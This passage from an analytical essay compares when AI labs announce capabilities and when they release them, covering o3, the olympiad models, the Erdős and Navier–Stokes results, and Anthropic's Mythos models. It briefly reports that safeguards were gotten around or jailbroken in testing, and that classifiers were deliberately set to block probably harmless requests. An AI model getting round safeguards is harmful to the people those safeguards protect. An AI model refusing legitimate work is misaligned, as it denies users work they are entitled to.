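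The mathematics score deserved more suspicion because OpenAI ran the test, owned the problems and led with its result from the most expensive setting. Chen's remark about aggressive settings was accurate, but few viewers would have realized from it that the ordinary score was less than half as high. The lower score would still have been impressive, at about five times the previous best.

The broadcast was a misleading description of the coming product. OpenAI used the same name for the system that set the records and the model it intended to sell, so customers had good reason to expect the same performance from both. A one-sentence warning that the product would have less computing power would have corrected that impression. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reasonably concluded that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution.

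ARC Prize still called the released o3, at its medium reasoning setting, the strongest publicly available model it had tested, with nearly double the score of typical models that follow a single line of reasoning. Its scores were lower than those of the model shown earlier, which fits both the publicity reading and ordinary lag. These two explanations differ on whether the full ability would ever go on sale.

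### A year to reach the same score

On December 11, 2025, about a year after the o3 broadcast, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize verified the score and estimated the cost at $11.64 a puzzle, in a statement that Willison quotes. The model used its highest reasoning setting, which any developer could select through the API.

Google may have publicly matched the score a week earlier. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored exactly 87.5 per cent that November, at a presumed $44.26 a puzzle. Google opened Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on December 4 (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). But as with o3, the preview's score may not carry over to the product, so GPT-5.2 Pro is the safer choice for the first public match.

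By that measure the release lag was 356 days, or 349 if Deep Think counts. That is about three times the 117 days customers waited for the model named "o3", which was weaker than the one shown, but the model that arrived after the longer wait was slightly better. Public models had also passed the December 2024 score on FrontierMath by then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 31.0 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 40.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 87 per cent on the corrected version of the main problem set, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

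The cost per puzzle fell from $4,560 to $11.64, a factor of about 390. That factor is uncertain because the original cost was an estimate. It would be about 290 with the first price that ARC Prize used, and about 2,900 with the second.

Vahdati and colleagues argue that the 390-fold fall in cost mostly reflects fewer parallel attempts, not more efficient reasoning. They are right that 1,024 attempts per puzzle was excessive, but cutting the attempts to six had already reduced the preview's cost to $26 and its score to 75.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the six-attempt run and scored almost 15 points higher, so something other than the number of attempts must have improved.

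The token prices point the same way. GPT-5.2 Pro's output costs $168 per million tokens, more than twice the rate ARC Prize used for the preview. At that price, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens of output, roughly a fifth of what the preview used for six attempts. (OpenAI may also do work behind the scenes that it doesn't bill by the token, in which case the true saving in computing power is smaller.)

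Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the test. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, without mentioning colours, and the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC material, whether or not Google intended it, but they could not tell how much this had raised the scores. The gains also extended beyond the oldest and best-known puzzles. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against 2.9 per cent for the released o3 at medium reasoning effort, though Chollet and colleagues suspect that models have been trained on material from that test as well.

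### An ability at any price

In December 2024 OpenAI showed that a machine could solve seven in eight of these puzzles, but not that anyone would pay for it to do so. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Even the six-attempt run cost five times that, and the record run cost about 900 times that.

GPT-5.2 Pro was still more than twice as expensive as a person. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen below the $5 estimate for a person, scoring 93.0 per cent at $1.88 a puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. They put the human cost much lower, at 30 to 60 cents, assuming a person on median wages takes a minute or two per puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, cost even less, scoring 84.7 per cent at 17 cents. Chollet had written on the day of the broadcast that the cost would probably fall a great deal within months or years and that people should plan for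 it. He was right, and anyone who dismissed o3 as too expensive would have been wrong within about 14 months.

ARC Prize responded to o3 by requiring every result it reports to include the cost. Its current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and marks some cost estimates as provisional until ARC Prize can retest the model after release. The limit would exclude the o3 run that scored 87.5 per cent, which ARC Prize now estimates cost $456,000 in total.

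Price matters less when a single answer is valuable. Few people would pay $4,560 to have a grid puzzle solved, but a company might pay that to find a serious flaw in its software, and a laboratory might pay far more for an idea that improves its next model. A developer can therefore use an expensive model on its own most important problems long before it can sell the model to the public. Customers need to know how well a model does at a price they would pay, while anyone judging what a developer can do in private needs the score at the largest budget the developer can afford. Running cost became an issue again with the olympiad models of 2025.

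## How soon does the ability reach the public? The 2025 olympiad models and later mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils from more than 100 countries write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 of the 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

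Neither company cited danger as a reason for withholding its model, so the wait that followed roughly shows how long release takes when safety is not the stated obstacle. Mathematics is also a useful test case because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

### Two gold medals in three days

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday, July 19. Alexander Wei, who led the small team behind the model, gave the details in a series of posts; Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes them at length. Wei wrote that the model had followed the contestants' rules, without the internet or other tools, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI had graded each proof separately and then agreed on a score. Wei called it an experimental research model and said OpenAI did not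 plan to release "anything with this level of math capability for several months".

Google DeepMind then announced a score on Monday that the olympiad's coordinators had certified. It used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. According to the company's statement in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Google had trained the model further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI said it had done "very little IMO-specific work".

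The two companies then disagreed about how long they should have waited to announce their results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the olympiad's board had asked all AI laboratories to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received their recognition. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until the award ceremony was over, which it had done. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was not taking part officially and may never have received the request that Google did. About two months earlier, OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs.

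The quarrel has little bearing on what the models could do, because both companies published their proofs. It is more relevant to whether the announcements were made for publicity. OpenAI gave up official grading and got the first headlines. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) said the timing looked intentional, because public models had just done badly on the same six problems in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates AI on new contest questions. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19.

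### Were the problems hard enough to show anything?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals were weak evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems were rated between 5 and 25. Google had already reported in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30, from the US national olympiad, and the company's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem was rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability.

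Chen's ratings, however, measure difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for AI models. Chen rated the first problem the easiest of the six, but no public model solved it in MathArena's tests. The problem asks how many lines of a certain slope can appear among lines that together cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The two experimental models solved the problem, but they used paragraphs of algebra where Chen's solution uses a sentence. Epoch AI suspected, perhaps rightly, that they had simply needed more thinking time to work around their poor spatial intuition.

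Epoch AI considered reliability the real accomplishment. Each model could submit only one solution to each problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. A gold medal in 2025 required full marks on all five, so modest gains in reliability made a large difference. A model with an 80 per cent chance of proving each problem would prove all five about one time in three, compared with about three times in four for a model with a 95 per cent chance. Public models could already solve some medium-hard problems some of the time, so it is worth tracking when they can reliably get such proofs right at the first submission.

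### Three routes outside OpenAI

The ability started to spread before the end of July, without any new model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a set of prompts that make a public model write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method solved five of the six problems. By October, Huang and Yang had obtained the same result with xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

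When Huang and Yang tried a simpler method, taking the best of 32 separate attempts, Gemini scored 31.6 per cent, Grok 21.4 per cent and GPT-5 38.1 per cent, all below the bronze standard. Choosing among 32 drafts can't help if every draft has a gap, but a model that finds the gap may be able to close it. Public models evidently had much of the July ability already, but needed a method and more computing power to use it.

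This replication has weaknesses. Huang and Yang could adjust their prompts after seeing the problems, and Epoch AI noted that nobody had registered the original experiment in advance or verified it independently. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions. Only people able to set up the pipeline could benefit from it, which excluded most chatbot subscribers.

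Google's own product arrived on August 1, eleven days after its announcement. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the company's AI Studio product, first wrote that the gold-medal model was now available to subscribers. He then posted a "quick correction" saying that they were getting a faster variation of it (preserved in Willison, 2025). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that the medal version takes hours to work through a hard problem, and that the faster one had reached bronze level on the same exam in the company's internal tests. According to VentureBeat, the subscription cost $249.99 a month and allowed a fixed number of questions a day. Google shared the medal version only with a small group of mathematicians and academics.

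As with o3, customers got a cheaper and weaker version of the model that had made the news. But Google told them so on the day of release and gave the weaker version's result on the same test it had advertised, a comparison OpenAI never gave o3's early customers. The episode closely fits ordinary lag, including the weaker performance on the showpiece task.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a third route to the public by releasing a model whose weights anyone could download. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports strong results in competition mathematics and describes the model's training. A computer can't mark a proof by comparing a final answer with the right one, so DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof and lists its faults. Because verifiers sometimes invent faults, it added a check on whether each fault was real. DeepSeek then trained a model to write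 proofs, rewarding it for good proofs and for finding and repairing its own mistakes before finishing. As this model improved, its proofs became harder to judge. DeepSeek spent more computing power on verification to label the difficult proofs without human graders, and used those labels to train a better verifier.

Brown had attributed OpenAI's result to new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, but he didn't describe them. It is unknown whether DeepSeek used similar ones. But four months after the olympiad, outsiders could read a working method for the same problem and run the resulting model on their own machines.

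### Looking for the "much better version"

On July 20, the day after OpenAI announced its olympiad model, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said a public release was possible by the end of the year. The Decoder reported that he later spoke of a "much better version" in the coming months. GPT-5 was not that version. Wei had said in July that it had nothing to do with the olympiad model.

The best candidate is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025, 145 days after the olympiad announcement. The date fits both Wei's "several months" and Tworek's forecast. The model's strongest version, GPT-5.2 Pro, also solved a simple version of an open problem in statistical learning theory from a 2019 conference. OpenAI said it did so without human pointers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But when journalists asked Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president for training research, which methods had improved the model, he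 declined to say exactly and mentioned only improvements across the board, including in the first stage of training (Fortune, 2025).

No OpenAI release is known to have included the promised version, but the training method may have reached customers before OpenAI made the promise. Tworek said that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched that same week, came from an earlier version of the same reinforcement learning system, built on an older base model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.)

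A promise of a "much better version" is also nearly impossible to break. Any later model that is better at mathematics will satisfy it, and only OpenAI knows whether that model is related to the olympiad model.

Brown wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues. If OpenAI had kept quiet until mid-November and released GPT-5.2 on the same day in December, the release lag would have been about four weeks, though customers would have got the model no sooner. A long lag can therefore mean that a company announced early, which weakens any argument for a growing private lead that rests on lengthening lags alone.

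### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including a Fields medalist, set a test called First Proof that was harder than the school olympiads. They gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research, all from different subfields. Each problem had taken its author weeks or months. Public models solved two. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought an unreleased model had probably solved at least five.

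Specialists could judge these proofs without the model, and such checking proved useful but slow. OpenAI first claimed six proofs and then withdrew one. It still qualified the revised figure with the word "likely", because a research proof can take experts far longer to read than an olympiad solution.

Readers couldn't tell from the finished proofs how much help the model had received. OpenAI gave it no proof strategies, but experts reviewed its output and asked it to expand some answers. Pachocki called the week a "chaotic sprint" and admitted that the method left much to be desired. The gap between five and two may therefore be due to the reviewers as well as the model. A fair comparison would have required giving a public model the same reviewers and computing power.

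OpenAI's next public model seems to have been GPT-5.4, which the news site Argus Report says was released on March 5, about three weeks later. The First Proof model could have been an early version of GPT-5.4, but the only evidence is the timing.

### Hobbyists, and then a famous conjecture

For several months, people with ordinary subscriptions kept pace with the laboratories. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. By January 4, 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had used it to solve one. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Price had dropped out of college. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Price asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy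 check it, and repeated the process. Huang and Yang had automated roughly the same method.

Price could not verify the proofs himself. On Christmas morning the pair had announced a solution to another problem, but Erdős had already settled that one in 1977. For the January result, Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify the logic. Harmonic's system had also solved the same five olympiad problems the previous July, working in formal language.

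Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though the companies had better ones. This is weak evidence against the companies' private models being far ahead of public ones in mathematics in early 2026, because far more people were trying the public models.

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of his best known. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed that the maximum number of pairs grows as *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases.

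OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton has shown that δ can be 0.014. Because δ stays fixed as *n* grows, these arrangements eventually have more pairs than the old grids. The standard grid construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Nobody had successfully applied that branch of algebra to the problem before.

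Outsiders could check a great deal in this case. Mathematicians from outside OpenAI verified the proof and wrote a companion paper that explained and simplified it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning and figures on how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power.

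OpenAI said it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model had failed to solve. The same month, a Google DeepMind team gave both figures, reporting that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Google's result was less impressive, but readers could work out that the agent failed about 97 per cent of the time, which anyone planning to use such a system would need to know.

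The next OpenAI model to reach the public was GPT-5.6, on July 9. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first limited it to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI had described the unit-distance model only as a new general-purpose reasoning model. That description fits GPT-5.6, but it would also fit almost any model the company was likely to release that summer. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results, and this time it named the unreleased model that produced them, Astra.

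### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had been unable to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up.

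According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model that found the proof was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which the company had begun releasing five days earlier. OpenAI had been training the new model since August 28 and had not finished. About 10,000 copies of it, working together as agents, needed 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

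The Lean version makes this the most thoroughly checkable of the three results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people need only check that the formal statement matches the original question. Even that can be contentious: Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. People can debate which question deserved the prize without access to the model.

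The proof doesn't show how independently the agents worked. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Altman told an audience that the agents had no boss and no hierarchy, and adds that no human mathematician guided them. The agents may well have had no leader among themselves, but OpenAI's written account describes its staff directing their work. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

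Outsiders also cannot trace everything that went into the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and Buckmaster had been putting his drafts into Codex. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but conceded that it could not rule out anonymised data from their use of its products having helped improve its models.

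Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work is the nearest thing to a replication with public tools. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's statement that the two had worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and made their breakthrough on August 15. A week later they had a machine-checked proof that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can reach infinite speed. GPT-5.6 had been public for little more than a month. This was an easier problem, and the pair had expertise that few customers have. Alpöge's employer also has unreleased models, so they may not have used only public ones. Still, their progress suggests that an expert with a public model was not far behind OpenAI's best internal system. Both teams also relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI.

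Most people could not have afforded to repeat OpenAI's result, even with the same model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The model had no public price, but Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens its agents produced across all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rates. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million.

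OpenAI's motives seem to have been mixed. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress and "what to expect from upcoming models", which amounts to a preview. It started the project after hearing rumours of a rival's success, and Altman said "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that it was concentrating on understanding the model and that its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", though nobody at the company had said anything similar about the olympiad model.

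### Has the Navier–Stokes model come out?

On November 2, Altman spoke at Adipec, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi (Gnana, 2026, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*). According to 凤凰网, he said the system that had solved Navier–Stokes was the next generation of GPT and would be released soon.

The first part of that remark has independent support. In a September 8 post that Smithsonian Magazine reproduces, OpenAI credited the proof to "an OpenAI next-generation model". The promise of an early release depends on the Chinese report, which is enthusiastic and mixes Altman's words with the writer's deductions. For example, the writer deduced that the model would appear as GPT-6.2 Astra, a name that had turned up in Codex's traffic.

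OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifteen days after the talk. The timing fits, but the product seems less like the September model than one would expect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has section headings for professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none for mathematics. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The new model's output costs $40 per million tokens, whereas Willison's calculation implies $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

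GPT-6.2 is cheaper and has a modest lead, so it does not obviously match the September model, which was described as "significantly more capable" while still in training. OpenAI may have distilled the September model into something smaller, released it with less reasoning time, or built GPT-6.2 separately and did not release the September model. A large gain in mathematics also might not show up on a test of office work. GPT-6.2 could plausibly be the September model, but OpenAI would have to confirm it.

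Running cost is a weaker explanation for holding the model back than one might assume from the use of 10,000 agents. According to 凤凰网, Andrew Curran, who follows the AI industry, analysed the technical reports on OpenAI's October results and found that the same model had solved more than 100 further problems from single prompts, with about three hours of reasoning each. If he is right, a useful version of the ability had become affordable within weeks, and the remaining reasons for the delay were polishing, safety work or a decision to wait.

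### What an unnamed model hides

OpenAI did not name the models behind its olympiad, First Proof, unit-distance and Navier–Stokes results. The table pairs each result with the most plausible later release.

| Result | Candidate release | Days between | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 19, 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 145 | Tworek's forecast of a release by the end of the year |
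| First Proof, February 13, 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 5, 2026 | 20 | Dates only |
| Unit distance, May 20, 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 | 50 | Dates only |
| Navier–Stokes, September 8, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 70 | Altman's reported remark |

If a pairing is wrong, the wait for that model was longer than the table shows or has not ended. The four results might also have come from fewer than four models. An observer can't tell whether OpenAI released a model unchanged, weakened it first or abandoned it for a successor. ARC Prize and Epoch AI could at least test o3, because a model was released under that name. Nobody could run the equivalent test on GPT-5.6, because a poor result would have proved only that it was the wrong model.

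Tracking the ability instead of the model avoids some of this, but an open problem can serve as a clean test only once. After a company publishes a proof, later models may train on it, so a public model that disproves the unit-distance conjecture today may be reproducing a proof from its training data. Outsiders then need unsolved problems of equal difficulty, and mathematicians often learn how hard a problem was only when somebody solves it. First Proof's organisers planned to address this by setting new problems, with a new round due in March 2026. If laboratories entered their unreleased models in each round and named them afterwards, outsiders could compare every product with the model that preceded it.

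OpenAI could answer most of these questions with less work. It has already measured how often its models solve the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing power. It could say which of those models it later sold, and under what names.

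## Do the 2026 delays break the pattern? Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a model because it was so good at breaking into computers. Both companies offered more evidence of danger than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2, but the delays ended much as earlier ones had. Within nine weeks of each announcement, the public could use most of what the developer had described, while only selected customers could use the strongest hacking ability. Access to voice copying had been limited in a similar way. GPT-6.1 Astra departs further from the pattern, because OpenAI cancelled it over the model's own behaviour.

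### What Mythos Preview could do to software

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it decided not to release Mythos Preview generally because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The company was most worried about the model's improved ability to find zero-days (flaws that a program's own developers don't know about) and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). Such flaws can survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. A model with that skill can search far more software than those people can, for attackers as well as defenders.

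Besides the old OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic described a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine. Anthropic said the model had made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples by the time of the announcement.

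In 2019 OpenAI could only predict what people would do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in existing software. By early June, about 50 partner organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. That total doesn't measure how much safer software had become, because it counts flaws whether or not anyone had repaired them, and unrepaired flaws will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

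*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling. The card was 244 pages long. Anthropic made wider release depend on better safeguards but set no threshold for them, so only Anthropic could decide when they were good enough.

### Outside tests and the charge of hype

Britain's AI Security Institute, which found in April tests that Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models, let it use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on a simulated company network. Results were still improving at that limit. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic had set for partners, which were $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The model succeeded in three of every ten attempts, so an attacker would pay at most about $42,000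 per success. A criminal gang could afford that if its targets were as poorly defended as the simulation. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that defenders will have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers use exploiting them.

The model failed the industrial simulation because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the institute tried again with a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck, but no model had finished the industrial simulation before. Unlike o3, which scored lower by the time OpenAI sold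 it, Mythos Preview improved while Anthropic was withholding it.

Some critics again suspected marketing. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former lead adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens officials into adopting rules that would suit it. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, called Mythos "much-hyped" and considered the April tests inconclusive because the institute couldn't tell whether the model would beat a well-defended target. Willison thought the same tests supported Anthropic's claims.

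Quinn and Willison were judging different claims. Willison meant that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, which the tests support. Quinn wanted to know whether it threatened well-run organisations, and the May results don't settle that because the institute reused the same two simulations. Those results do seem to weaken Quinn's other doubt, that the model struggled with long and complicated attacks.

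Hacking tests cannot settle Sacks's charge about Anthropic's motives. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, the institute's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge those motives. A company can describe a danger accurately and still be doing so because the description helps its business. The tests do count against the cruder charge that Anthropic made up or greatly exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do.

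### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together on June 9, are the same underlying model with different filters. Fable 5's classifiers send risky requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic lifts the hacking filters for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the hacking filters but remove the biology ones. A developer that can vary a model's filters by user no longer has to choose between releasing the model and withholding it.

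Dividing the model also let Anthropic release it sooner. A filter that stops only harmful requests is hard to build, because a defender and an attacker may both ask the model to find the flaws in a program. Anthropic instead set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material, but legitimate users sometimes have their ordinary work sent to the weaker model.

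The biology filter was even cruder and sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than AI systems designed for work on proteins. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic said it was accepting overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could.

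The public waited 63 days for Fable 5, less than half the probable wait for OpenAI's olympiad model, which nobody had called dangerous. Anthropic was helped by the crude filters and by already serving Mythos Preview to outside organisations, which meant it had done part of the ordinary work of a launch before announcing one.

The safeguards held up well in early tests, though not perfectly. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade the filters. An outside firm made single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic replied that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow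 and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including businesses' traffic.

The claim that Fable 5 brought the withheld ability to the public depends on two of Anthropic's own comparisons. Anthropic judged Fable 5 equal to Mythos 5 outside the filtered areas, and Mythos 5 equal to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Glasswing partners had access to all three models and could check both comparisons on their own work.

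### The export controls

The US Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch. The order barred foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted to Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order removed a product because of capabilities that customers could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but others can repeat the tests because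 those models are on sale.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the department sent a letter letting Anthropic restore it to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. This order makes sense if the government cared more about who was using a model than about which filters it had. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1 (Fortune, 2026), after adding the new classifier and promising the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

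Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure.

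Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own publicity for the order, writing, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." This is the sharpest version of the marketing charge, but it also points to a risk that advertising normally lacks. The company lost its best public product for almost three weeks, in the same month that it filed for a stock-market listing. In the economists' model of vaporware, firms can boast without consequence. A warning that officials might act on is riskier for the company, so readers have slightly more reason to believe the next one.

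Anthropic's losses from the order are weak evidence about its motives in April, however, because it could hardly have expected an order that Kahn calls unprecedented. The warnings may not even have caused the order. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security.

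### Who can use the hacking ability now

About 200 firms had access to Mythos models by June 2026. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing, its hand-picked partnership, with a programme that security teams can apply to join, which has three tiers of access. Glasswing members moved into the tier called Specialized Access. A separate programme admits life scientists. As of November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model was available only to organisations that the company had vetted through these programmes.

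Running cost doesn't explain the restriction. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's price. The public version, Fable 5.2, again uses the same underlying model. The safeguards make little difference in some fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3.

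Anthropic's main product line has meanwhile caught up with models that the company recently limited to a few users. The table shows scores that Anthropic measured on two hacking tests and one protein design test. It tested Opus 5.5 with the safeguards removed.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
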